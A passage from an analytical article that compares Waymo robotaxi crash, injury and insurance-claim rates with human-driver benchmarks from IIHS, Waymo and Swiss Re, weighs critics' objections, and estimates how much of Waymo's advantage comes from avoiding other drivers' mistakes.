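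Teoh and colleagues checked their classifications against mentions of police involvement in the federal records. The records mentioned police in 68% of the crashes classed as reportable, 42% of those classed as possibly reportable and 16% of the rest, which supports the researchers' judgment. They think their count is, if anything, too high, because the records don't mention police in about a third of the crashes they classed as reportable. But the 16% amounts to about 90 crashes that involved police and weren't counted, so the count could also be too low. Some of those 90 may be minor bumps that attracted police only because a robotaxi was involved.

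Waymo had 64 reportable crash involvements in almost exactly 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had about 900,000 police-reported involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. The human data came from the urban areas around the same cities and excluded freeways. Teoh and colleagues didn't adjust the human data for unreported crashes.

Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, which corresponds to a reduction of 60% to 75%. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd used a similar method on test cars from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, and found a 64% lower rate.

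The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that result is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been about 48% lower than the human rate.

The evidence from San Francisco is stronger. Waymo had 25 reportable crashes there, and at the human rate it would have had about 38. Given the uncertainty in a count of 25, a simple calculation puts the reduction between 4% and 58%. Waymo's cars were probably better than human drivers there by this measure, but the advantage could have been small.

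Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers, based on 14 Waymo crashes. Its rate was 61% lower for crashes at an angle, which are common at intersections, and 85% lower for single-vehicle crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only three of them. The uncertainty interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.7 times the human rate, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than for humans. Waymo's later total of 9 cyclist injury crashes, with 65 expected, is much better evidence.

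In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that "on a limited scale" these cars are safer than human drivers. He added that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues would like NHTSA to make every company report its mileage and to mark one main record for each crash, so researchers don't have to repeat this work by hand as the number of crashes grows.

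### Who has to pay

Both studies count a crash against Waymo even if its car was standing still at a red light. Insurance claims reflect fault more closely, because third-party liability insurance pays for harm that the insured driver does to other people. If someone drives into the back of a stopped Waymo, the claim would normally go to that person's insurer, but if the Waymo pulls out and hits someone, the claim is made against Waymo.

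Swiss Re used liability claims to compare Waymo with human drivers over 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through July 2024. The researchers estimated how many claims human drivers would have faced over the same distance, using insurance data for the zip codes where Waymo drove. They treated a claim that ended in a payment, or probably would, as a sign that the insured party was at least partly responsible.

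NBC Bay Area reported that Waymo faced nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, while human drivers would have faced about 78 and 26. That is 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The injury figure is uncertain because it rests on only two claims, but the reduction was probably at least 70%.

Waymo (2024) also compared its cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars often have features such as automatic emergency braking, and their drivers had fewer claims than drivers in general. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the drivers of these newer cars, so vehicle age explains little of the difference between Waymo and drivers in general.

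An earlier Swiss Re study covered only 3.8 million miles. According to Waymo, it found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims. Their absence over so few miles was weak evidence, and the later study is more useful because Waymo eventually faced some injury claims.

Waymo concluded that it had no responsibility in "the vast majority" of its cars' collisions. The claims are better evidence for the comparison with human drivers than for that conclusion, because many people don't file a claim after a minor crash. If they are equally unlikely to claim against Waymo and against a human driver, the percentage difference between the two stays the same, but the number of claims understates how many crashes Waymo was responsible for.

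Payments also don't follow fault exactly. An insurer may settle a weak claim because fighting it would cost more. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric" for this reason, though she called them a very good one. It's unclear whether people are more or less willing to pursue a claim against a large company than against another driver.

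### Why the percentages differ

Waymo's data and the IIHS study give almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%. The rates for individual cities show that this agreement is partly a coincidence. The table gives injury crash involvements per million miles.

| City | Waymo cars, by Waymo's count | Human drivers, by Waymo's benchmark | Difference | Waymo cars, as Teoh and colleagues counted | Human drivers, in the same study | Difference |
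|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 0.25 | 1.33 | −81% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 0.39 | 1.73 | −77% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 0 | 1.42 | −100% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

Waymo's total also includes Atlanta. The Austin result in the IIHS study covers so few miles that human drivers would probably have had no more than one injury crash over the same distance.

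Waymo's own data show about twice as many injury crashes per mile as the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. This is probably mainly because Waymo counts every reported injury, however slight, while Teoh and colleagues left out crashes that a person wouldn't have reported to the police. Waymo's data also run 18 months longer.

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about 1.47 times the IIHS rate in Phoenix and 1.44 times in Los Angeles, almost exactly the difference that correcting for unreported crashes would produce. In those two cities, the studies seem to have similar rates of police-reported injury crashes for human drivers and to differ only in how they account for unreported ones.

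In San Francisco, Waymo's human rate is more than five times the IIHS rate. Without the correction, it would fall from 6.71 to about 4.6, still well over three times the IIHS rate. Geography probably explains much of the remaining gap. Waymo weights its benchmark toward the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and crash rates are generally higher in dense areas. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other places where Waymo didn't operate at the time.

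The choice of benchmark affects Waymo's percentage reductions more than differences in its own performance do. By the company's count, its cars had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in all five areas, while its human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, so the 90% reduction in San Francisco reflects the higher human rate there and doesn't mean that the cars drive better than in Phoenix.

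Crash severity explains another part of the spread. The IIHS study's 68% reduction covers all crashes that a person would report, including those that only damage a car. The reduction was 63% for crashes without injuries and 81% for crashes with them. In Waymo's data, the reduction rises from 82% for crashes with any injury to 95% for those with serious injuries. Waymo's cars seem better at avoiding severe crashes than minor ones, though some of the difference arises because they often have nobody inside to get hurt.

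The Swiss Re reductions are larger than the others for crashes of similar severity, and a likely reason is that liability claims depend on fault. Waymo's cars can do little to avoid some crashes in which another driver hits them from behind, which limits how far the crash rate can fall. Those crashes rarely lead to a liability claim against Waymo, so they limit the fall in claims less. But the study had only two injury claims, so the gap between 92% fewer claims and 82% fewer injury crashes could also be chance.

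## Is the comparison with human drivers fair?

Critics have challenged nearly every step in the comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. In Bloomberg, Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) gathered doubts from several independent researchers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answered him point by point. Its author discloses being married to a Google employee. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate how much most of the objections matter.

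Some of the researchers involved had already agreed on how to make such comparisons. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist* (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), made 15 recommendations for comparing the crash records of automated vehicles with a benchmark. They advised researchers to match the crashes and mileage on both sides as closely as possible, publish their methods and limitations, and draw only the conclusions that their data support. Where doubt remains, researchers should test other assumptions or choose ones that make the automated vehicles look worse.

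Researchers from Waymo, its former rival Cruise, IIHS, Swiss Re, several universities and others wrote the checklist. They include the lead author on Waymo's crash study and the lead author on the IIHS study. The advice is sensible, but a study can follow all of it without being independent, and Waymo's researchers assessed their own compliance.

### Crashes that nobody reports

Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, partly because they don't want their insurance to cost more, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains. Waymo's correction for these unreported crashes favors Waymo, so it matters whether the correction is too large.

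Without the correction, the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers would fall from about 1,024 to 696. Waymo's 183 would still be 74% fewer, compared with 82% fewer with the correction, so the correction adds at most 8 percentage points to Waymo's advantage.

Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place, so a national estimate may not fit its cities. It also can't easily calculate a margin of error for the estimate, which combines police, insurance and telephone survey data. The airbag comparison avoids these problems because it doesn't adjust for underreporting, and it also gives an 82% reduction. If human drivers fail to report some crashes with airbag deployments, the true reduction is larger.

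Teoh and colleagues pointed out that scaling up the human count assumes that unreported human crashes resemble the minor crashes that robotaxi companies report. Their own test, whether a reasonable person would have called the police, avoids that assumption but depends heavily on their judgment. They counted 64 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes they considered. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06.

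The 372 crashes include bumps that few people would report, so that doesn't mean Waymo is worse than human drivers. But the result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers count. Waymo's lead would disappear if about 139 of the 308 crashes they left out should have been counted. If the records mention police in 16% of those 308, the same share as for all companies, counting that 16% would add about 49 crashes to Waymo's total and shrink its advantage from 68% to 44%.

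### Crash reports written by the company

Teoh and colleagues judged each crash largely from a description written by the company whose car was in it. Nearly all the descriptions had passages blacked out, and phrases such as "sustained minor damage" can mean many things. A company could make its record look better by playing down its crashes in these descriptions.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* tested how much these descriptions leave out. Its author, Doyeon Jang, had an AI model read the descriptions from all companies and apply a similar reasonable-person test. Jang then checked the results against the separate fields in which companies record injuries, airbags and police involvement. The model classed some crashes as not worth reporting because the description never mentioned the fact that should have counted:

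| Fact recorded elsewhere in the report | Crashes | Missed because the description omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 241 | 18 (7.5%) |
| Airbag deployment | 112 | 20 (17.9%) |
| Police agency named | 512 | 237 (46.3%) |

These omissions would lower a count based only on the descriptions. The IIHS researchers partly avoided this problem because they automatically counted any crash with a recorded airbag deployment. Waymo's injury count relies mainly on the injury field, and its serious-injury count uses police reports.

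The wording of the companies' descriptions also affects who seems to have hit whom. In 26 crashes, data on where the vehicles made contact indicated that the automated car had struck something. The AI model classified only seven of those crashes that way from the descriptions. Claims about blame therefore need care, but the total number of crashes doesn't change.

Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, told Zipper that he hadn't seen an unbiased, transparent analysis and didn't have the raw data. The Argument replied that anyone can download Waymo's crash data, and that the newsletter Understanding AI regularly checks the reports and has occasionally found errors. Timothy Lee, who writes for the newsletter, agreed that the analysis would be more credible if it didn't come from Waymo. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly addresses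 that concern.

Both studies still rely on Waymo for its mileage. But if its cars' crash rate were really no different from that of human drivers, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to produce an 82% reduction.

Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help, and Missy Cummings argues that a safety claim is incomplete without details of this "human babysitting". Waymo replied that an outside auditor had found its remote assistance followed industry best practice. The crash rate already includes any good or harm the staff do, so the comparison with human drivers still holds for the service as a whole. It could stop holding if Waymo added many more cars without enough staff to support them.

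### Easier roads

Liu also objects that Waymo has mostly driven on city streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also drive on much faster roads. The IIHS data support his description. Of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes, 48% happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes (10% of those with a recorded speed limit). Even though the study excluded freeways, at least a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none.

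Slower roads seem to make crashes milder. Among Level 4 crashes across all companies, the IIHS researchers judged 18% of those on roads with limits of 25 mph or less to be reportable, compared with 29% at 30 to 45 mph and 44% above that. But dense city streets also have more junctions, pedestrians and parked cars, so slow roads could make Waymo's crashes more frequent but less severe. Working out the net effect would require mileage by speed limit, which nobody has published.

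Waymo's adjustment by location addresses part of this. But it doesn't separate a quiet street from a busy one around the corner, so it could still make Waymo look safer than it is if its cars use the easier streets more than human drivers do. It also doesn't account for the time of day. That probably makes Waymo look worse, because crash rates are generally higher late at night and 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

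Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human rate even without adjusting for location or correcting for unreported crashes. The IIHS human rate, which includes neither adjustment, is 1.49 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate, by its own count, is 0.67, or 55% lower. In San Francisco, where the choice of benchmark makes the biggest difference, the human rate is 1.27 and Waymo's is 0.67, or 47% lower. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes injuries too slight for anyone to have called the police.

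Both studies left out freeways, which avoids a mismatch but limits what the results cover. In the IIHS data, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways, and the 68% reduction doesn't measure how Waymo would do there.

The objection also fails if we compare Waymo with the whole country. The national rate for 2022, which includes freeways and rural roads, was about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. That is lower than the 4.06 for human drivers on surface streets in Waymo's cities, but Waymo's rate of 1.28 is still 61% below the national rate.

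### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study's reportable crashes were empty. Six of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with someone inside the Waymo.

Koopman, who calls Waymo's safety claims "overstated", told Zipper that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty. If a robotaxi carries one person half the time and nobody the other half, it averages 0.5 occupants. An ordinary taxi with a driver, and a passenger half the time, averages 1.5. Koopman would therefore expect a robotaxi to do only a third as much harm to its occupants, even if it drove no better than the taxi.

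Trips without passengers could explain much of the 82% reduction if everyone injured were inside the Waymo, but Waymo's count also includes people outside its cars. A pedestrian is just as exposed whether or not the car is empty.

The IIHS figures allow a rough estimate. If the 31 empty cars had been carrying people, and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of the occupied cars, the number of crashes with an injury or an unknown outcome would have risen by 39%, from 21 to about 29. Increasing Waymo's overall injury count by the same proportion would reduce its advantage from 82% to 75%.

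*Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company but only the more serious crashes. Of those, 14% of crashes with an empty automated car caused an injury, compared with 44% when the car was occupied and 66% for human drivers. Using the automated cars' figures instead would reduce Waymo's advantage to about 72%. The paper attributes about 42% of the difference in severity between automated and human crashes to empty cars. This percentage applies to how often a crash causes an injury once it has happened, not to Waymo's lower crash rate.

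Both estimates assume that empty and occupied cars have similar crashes. They may not, because cars carrying passengers take different routes, at different times, than cars returning to a depot.

Airbag deployments are a better check because Waymo says its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, so hard impacts can be counted even when the car is empty. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82% less common for Waymo than for human drivers, and crashes in which the Waymo's own airbag deployed were 95% less common. Airbag data are less useful for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, but whether the car is empty also matters least in those crashes.

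### Compared with which human?

Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that the human average used to judge self-driving cars includes the worst drivers. A careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi might want to know how it compares with their own driving.

Waymo defends the average because it measures how road safety changes when its cars replace the driving people do now. Comparing the cars with sober or attentive drivers is also reasonable, but only the average is easy to calculate. A crash rate for sober drivers requires knowing how many miles sober people drive, and there is no good local data on that. A rate for NIEON, Waymo's always-attentive reference driver, would be even harder to calculate.

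Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the average driver's, so a careful driver would have to be about 5.6 times as safe as average to match it. For serious injuries, Waymo had 3 crashes compared with about 58 expected, so the driver would have to be about 19 times as safe.

A driver would find it difficult to be 5.6 times as safe as average without also being good at avoiding other people's mistakes. If every crash involved two cars, a driver who never started one would be only twice as safe as average. To be 5.6 times as safe, that driver would also have to avoid nearly two-thirds of the crashes that other drivers started.

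Drivers of newer cars are only a slightly tougher benchmark than drivers in general. Swiss Re's results imply that these drivers had roughly 15% to 20% fewer liability claims, and comparing Waymo with them narrowed its advantage by two percentage points.

Professional drivers might be a tougher benchmark. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) covered a July report by a research program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans that compared Waymo's national record with that of New York's for-hire drivers. The report found that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile, but 1.5 times the rate of crashes with a death or serious injury. The second result was based on 3 crashes involving Waymo and 16 involving the New York drivers.

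Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, examined one of the three. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla going 98 mph hit the line of stopped cars, killing someone in another car. Without that crash, the two rates would have been about equal. A fair comparison should still include it, since for-hire drivers also get hit while waiting at lights, but a result that one such crash can change is very weak.

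The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data on serious crashes, so their claim that New York's for-hire drivers are 14 times as safe as typical drivers is not a sound basis for judging Waymo. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now describes Waymo's record as "encouraging", but still argues that companies should have to compare themselves with professional drivers before getting a license. That requirement seems reasonable where robotaxis mostly replace taxis, if cities publish reliable data on the human drivers.

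### More driving

All the comparisons so far are per mile. Robotaxis could be safer per mile and still add crashes if they led to much more driving. Zipper gives the example of automated cars that are 20% safer than human drivers but increase total driving by 30%. If they did all the driving, crashes would rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04.

Waymo replies that its cars prevent over 80% of serious crashes, so total driving would have to rise by over 80% before crashes increased. That calculation is wrong. If Waymo's cars took over all driving and kept their present injury crash rate, total mileage could grow to 5.6 times today's level before injury crashes rose. But if they replaced no human driving, every mile they drove would add some risk.

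What matters is how much human driving each robotaxi mile replaces:

change in crashes = (robotaxi miles × robotaxi crash rate) − (human miles replaced × human crash rate)

Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the human rate, so injury crashes fall as long as each robotaxi mile replaces more than 0.18 miles of human driving. This calculation leaves out any effect of congestion on other drivers.

The Hunter College and Open Plans report also estimated the extra driving, and the retraction didn't cover that part. According to Streetsblog (2026), Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for Uber, Lyft and similar cars in New York. Each passenger mile therefore takes 1.71 miles of driving instead of 1.49, or 14.8% more. If the ride-hail driver is as safe as the average driver, replacing that driver with a Waymo would still cut injury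 crashes by about 79% per trip. Replacing a trip in someone's own car, which drives no empty miles, would cut them by about 69%.

A robotaxi adds driving instead of replacing it if the passenger would otherwise have taken the subway or stayed at home. The report estimated that 2,000 robotaxis in New York, with no reduction in other taxi trips, would add 293,800 miles a day. At Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, they would be in about 72 such crashes a year. The rate could be different on New York's streets, and the city's scarce parking could force the cars to drive around empty for longer than they do in California.

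Waymo told Streetsblog that its share of empty driving is falling and that its cars would be a small fraction of New York's for-hire fleet. The company also wants to draw people out of their own cars, but Streetsblog (2026) reported in April that Waymo had offered no proof that this was happening. Surveys asking passengers how they would otherwise have traveled would help settle the question.

### Could the objections reverse the result?

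The objections could be more serious in combination, so the table applies several of them to Waymo's injury crash figures one at a time, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above.

| Change to the comparison | Waymo's advantage |
|---|---|
| Waymo's published comparison | 82% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Empty cars treated as occupied, using the IIHS figures | 64% |
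| 14.8% more driving for the same trips | 58% |
| IIHS human rate, without the location adjustment | 28% |

The last row understates Waymo's advantage because it compares a broad count of Waymo's injuries with a narrower count for human drivers. Even in that row, Waymo does better than the average driver. Missing crash reports could reduce the advantage further, but many injuries would have to be unreported to eliminate it.

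Under the harsher assumptions, comparing Waymo with a better human driver could reverse the result. At a 58% advantage, a driver about 2.4 times as safe as average would match Waymo, and some careful drivers may well be that good. Extra traffic could also reverse the result for the public as a whole. If robotaxis mainly replaced trains, buses and walking, more people could be hurt on the roads even if Waymo's cars kept their lower crash rate per mile.

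## How much of the gain comes from avoiding other people's mistakes?

Avoiding other people's mistakes probably accounts for between a quarter and two-fifths of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. The rest comes from Waymo's cars rarely causing crashes themselves. Neither IIHS nor Waymo reports this split, so the estimate below is a new calculation from their counts, and it depends on assumptions that neither has endorsed.

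### Waymo's part in its own crashes

For IIHS, Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports and judged whether the automated car contributed most to each crash. These judgments are opinions based on short descriptions and have no legal force. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes they counted as reportable, they judged that the Waymo car contributed most in 5, might have in another 5, and did not in 54.

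The researchers separately recorded whether the Waymo struck the other party, which it did in 11 of the 64 crashes. A car can contribute to a crash without striking the other party, for example by running a red light and being hit in the side by a driver who had a green one. Among 53 reportable rear-end crashes involving any company's automated cars, the automated car ran into the vehicle ahead in only 3, but the researchers thought it was or might have been the primary contributor in 7. In at least four of those seven, any contribution must have come in some other way, perhaps from braking suddenly.

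Rear-end crashes between two cars give the simplest comparison, because each has one car that strikes and one that is struck. Human drivers therefore have the same rate of both, 0.43 per million miles. Over Waymo's 50 million miles, they would have hit the car ahead about 22 times and been hit from behind equally often. Waymo's cars hit the car ahead twice (91% less often) and were hit from behind 13 times (40% less often).

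Chance can't explain the first difference, but it might explain the second. Waymo's cars were rear-ended at 0.60 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 1.03, so their true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower than the human rate to 3% higher.

Taken at face value, these numbers mean Waymo avoided about 28 rear-end crashes. In about 20 of them (69%), the Waymo would have hit the vehicle in front.

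### Splitting the human crash rate

To extend this to every type of crash, we need to know how often human drivers are the primary contributor. Teoh and colleagues didn't judge who the primary contributor was in the human crashes, but we can estimate this from their vehicle counts. If we assume that every crash has exactly one primary contributor, and that it is always one of the drivers, then there are as many primary contributors as crashes.

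The human data contain 119,707 vehicles in single-vehicle crashes, 625,297 in two-vehicle crashes and 140,802 in larger ones. If the larger crashes involved three vehicles each, the number of crashes is:

119,707 + (625,297 ÷ 2) + (140,802 ÷ 3) ≈ 479,000

Human drivers had 2.16 crashes per million miles over 222 billion miles. They had 4.06 crash involvements per million miles, so they were the primary contributor in 2.16 of these involvements and the other party in the remaining 1.90. Waymo's rates come directly from the researchers' judgments, with the five "maybe" crashes counted either way.

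| Involvements per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo, "maybe" counted as yes | Waymo, "maybe" counted as no |
|---|---|---|---|
| As primary contributor | 2.16 | 0.20 (−91%) | 0.10 (−95%) |
| As the other party | 1.90 | 1.08 (−43%) | 1.18 (−38%) |
| **Total** | **4.06** | **1.28** | **1.28** |

Waymo's total is lower by 2.78 involvements per million miles. Between 1.96 and 2.06 of that (70% to 74%) comes from starting fewer crashes, and between 0.72 and 0.82 (26% to 30%) comes from avoiding crashes that someone else would have started. The first part is a net figure, the human errors that Waymo's cars don't make minus any new kinds of error that they do.

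### Testing the assumptions

Two older results suggest that the split is about right. In the calculation, human drivers are the primary contributor in 53% of their crash involvements. NHTSA's survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007, which used a different method, attributed the last failure before the crash to 52% of the drivers involved. For Waymo, Swiss Re found 88% fewer liability claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. These claims roughly follow fault, so they should fall by about as much as the crashes that Waymo starts, which fell by 91% to 95% in the table.

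The assumption that a driver is always the primary contributor is wrong for some crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. The human data include about 30,000 vehicles in such crashes. If the pedestrian or cyclist was the primary contributor in half of these crashes, the share of Waymo's gain that comes from avoiding other people's mistakes rises by about two percentage points.

The researchers relied on Waymo's own descriptions, so they may also have misjudged some crashes. But starting fewer crashes would still account for at least half of the gain unless Waymo was the primary contributor in more than 38 of the 64 crashes. For that to be true, the researchers would have to be wrong about more than half of the 54 crashes in which they decided Waymo was not the primary contributor.

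The estimate is imprecise because there are so few Waymo crashes. The reduction in crashes started by others could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 57%, so avoiding those crashes would account for 16% to 36% of the total gain.

A harder problem is that many crashes require a mistake on both sides. If a driver runs a red light and hits someone who is looking at a phone, the calculation counts the crash as the first driver's mistake, even though an attentive second driver might have braked in time. A Waymo that avoids the same crash in the second driver's place is credited with handling another person's mistake, although it succeeds partly because it isn't distracted. The split therefore divides crashes by who contributed most, and can't separate the benefit of fast reactions from the benefit of paying attention.

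No car could avoid all of these crashes. The Waymo was stationary before impact in 28 of the 64 reportable crashes, so quicker braking would have made no difference in those.

### Injury crashes, type by type

Waymo's own data cover more than five times as many miles, but Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, on the grounds that fault is a legal question. It is still possible to work out limits by assuming that other people started every Waymo crash of a given type. That assumption makes Waymo's record of avoiding other people's mistakes look as bad as possible for that type, so any improvement that remains must be real, provided the human benchmark is right.

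Human drivers in Waymo's place would have been involved in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Nearly all such crashes should have one driver who contributed most, and that would have been the other driver in about half of them, or 202. Waymo was involved in 15 in total. Even if the other driver contributed most to all 15, Waymo avoided about 93% of the intersection crashes to which other drivers would have contributed most.

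That result holds up fairly well with a benchmark less favorable to Waymo. The 404 includes a correction for unreported crashes and an adjustment for where Waymo's cars drive. In release notes for its crash data, Waymo (2025) reports that the location adjustment raised the human injury rate by 29% when the company introduced it in 2024. If both adjustments apply equally to every type of crash, removing them cuts the 404 to about 213, or 106 as the other party. Waymo would still have avoided at least 86% of these. For crashes with an airbag deployment, which Waymo does not correct for underreporting, the minimum is 90%.

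The same method shows almost no gain from avoiding other people's mistakes in front-to-rear crashes. Human drivers would have been involved in such crashes with an injury 169 times, and about 85 of those times their car would have been the one struck. Waymo's cars were involved 88 times. If another car hit the Waymo from behind every time, Waymo's cars were struck about as often as human drivers' cars would have been, and the whole improvement came from not running into the car ahead.

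The 88 rear-end crashes probably include some in which the Waymo hit the car ahead. In the IIHS data, Waymos were hit 13 times and hit another car twice. If the 88 crashes split the same way, Waymos were hit from behind in about 76 and hit the car ahead in about 12. They would then have been hit from behind 10% less often than expected and have hit the car ahead 86% less often than expected.

A rough total for all crash types requires a rule for dividing human drivers' crashes by who started them. The table below counts single-vehicle crashes as started by the driver, secondary crashes as started by someone else, and every other type as split evenly between the two. The IIHS column uses the split calculated earlier.

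| | Reportable crashes (IIHS) | Injury crashes (Waymo) | Airbag crashes (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from human drivers | 203 | 1,024 | 437 |
| Expected, started by someone else | 95 | 504 | 207 |
| Waymo's actual crashes | 64 | 183 | 80 |
| Reduction in crashes started by others, if others started all of Waymo's | 33% | 64% | 61% |
| Share of the total gain, on that assumption | 22% | 38% | 35% |
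| Share of the total gain, if Waymo started a fifth of its crashes | 31% | 43% | 40% |

The last row uses a fifth because Teoh and colleagues thought the automated car was or might have been the primary contributor in 11 of 55 reportable crashes with an injury or an unknown outcome. Those 55 crashes involved cars from all companies, including cars with a human supervisor, so the proportion could be different for driverless Waymos.

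The rule for dividing the crashes is crude, but the result doesn't depend much on its details. Splitting secondary crashes evenly would lower the 38% to 35%. Kusano and colleagues treated the car as the responder in 74% of minor pedestrian crashes, and assuming that pedestrians started that share of pedestrian crashes here would raise the 38% to 41%.

### Why the two sources give different answers

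Avoiding other people's mistakes accounts for more of the gain in Waymo's data than in the IIHS data. Much of this difference could come from the human crash rate used as a benchmark. If others start nearly all of Waymo's remaining crashes, a higher benchmark makes Waymo look much better at avoiding those crashes but hardly changes its results for the crashes it starts, which are already close to zero.

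Removing both of Waymo's adjustments from the injury comparison lowers the expected number of injury crashes started by others from 504 to about 265, and Waymo's minimum reduction in these crashes from 64% to 31%. The share of the gain that comes from avoiding these crashes drops from 38% to 23%, close to the 22% in the IIHS data.

Waymo's record on being hit from behind also looks worse with both adjustments removed. Human drivers would have been hit from behind in about 45 injury crashes, compared with up to 88 for Waymo. This comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because its count includes injuries too slight to reach a police report. Still, depending on the benchmark, Waymo's cars are hit from behind less often than human-driven cars, equally often or more often.

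Waymo's cars also seem to cope with other people's mistakes better in severe crashes than in minor ones. The airbag comparison is probably the best evidence for this, because counts of airbag deployments are less affected by differences in reporting. The only adjustment in that comparison is for location, and it raised the benchmark by 18% when Waymo introduced it. Without the adjustment, avoiding other people's mistakes would still account for at least 33% of the gain.

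The intersection data suggest the same thing. Teoh and colleagues counted 23 Waymo crashes in which one vehicle hit another's side or the two met at an angle. Human drivers would have had about 59, of which someone else would have started about 29. If others started all 23 of Waymo's crashes, Waymo avoided about 22% of such crashes, far less than the 93% for injury crashes at intersections.

Cars that brake early but can't stop in time could produce this pattern by turning injury crashes into ones with only minor damage. In one such case from the Chandler simulations, Waymo's system cut the impact speed from 39 to 13 mph. The crash would still be reportable, but it might no longer injure anyone or set off an airbag.

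But the two groups of crashes don't match exactly. Waymo's benchmark works out to 1.49 involvements in intersection injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS rate for side and angle crashes is lower, at 1.18, even though it includes crashes without injuries. The adjustments explain some of this, as does the way the two studies sort crashes into types. So the difference between 22% and 93% is too large to attribute to severity alone.

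The dates also differ. The IIHS data end in December 2024, and Waymo's cars drove over 80% of their 271 million miles after that. Waymo's software may have become better at avoiding other people's mistakes since then, but we can't use the published totals to separate any improvement from the effects of crash severity and the benchmark.

### Data that would narrow the range

The easiest improvement would be to find out which car was struck in Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes. Waymo's downloadable list of crashes has a column for the type of crash but none for which vehicle struck the other, according to the data dictionary in its September 2025 release notes. The list also gives each crash's federal report number, so researchers could look up the descriptions and sort the crashes by hand.

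As a more lasting solution, Teoh and colleagues propose that companies' reports use the same detailed crash-type codes as NHTSA's existing databases, which would reduce the need to interpret each description. Researchers could also read a sample of police reports on human drivers' crashes and judge the primary contributor in the same way as for Waymo's crashes. That would replace the assumption of one contributing driver per crash with a measurement.

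Anyone who repeats the IIHS analysis with newer reports will need to allow for a change in the reporting rules. According to Waymo's summary, since June 2025 companies haven't had to report a two-vehicle crash that causes no injuries and no more than $1,000 of damage unless their own car struck the other vehicle. Because minor crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo may now go unreported, the share of all reported crashes in which the Waymo hit the other vehicle could rise even if Waymo's cars drive exactly as before. Waymo doesn't expect the change to affect its counts of injury and airbag crashes.

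Even perfect crash reports would leave out conflicts that end without a collision. Human drivers and Waymo's cars both avoid crashing in most of the conflicts that other people cause. If Waymo published how often other road users cut across its cars or ran red lights in front of them, researchers could calculate what share of those conflicts ended in a crash. Comparing that with the share in recordings of human driving would show whether Waymo's cars respond better or meet fewer dangerous drivers.

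## Do these cars cope better with animals and road hazards?

They may well cope better, but the evidence is much thinner than for crashes with other road users. Waymo's results have separate rows for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, but none for animals, debris or floodwater. The remaining evidence is a few individual cases, a recall and some indirect clues in the crash totals. The recall is the most informative because it revealed that Waymo's cars could detect deep water on a faster road and drive into it anyway.

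### How often people hit animals and debris

In 2023, US police recorded 337,647 crashes that began with a vehicle hitting a live animal, according to NHTSA. That was 5.5% of all police-reported crashes. Most only damaged the vehicle, but 40,950 caused injuries and 218 were fatal.

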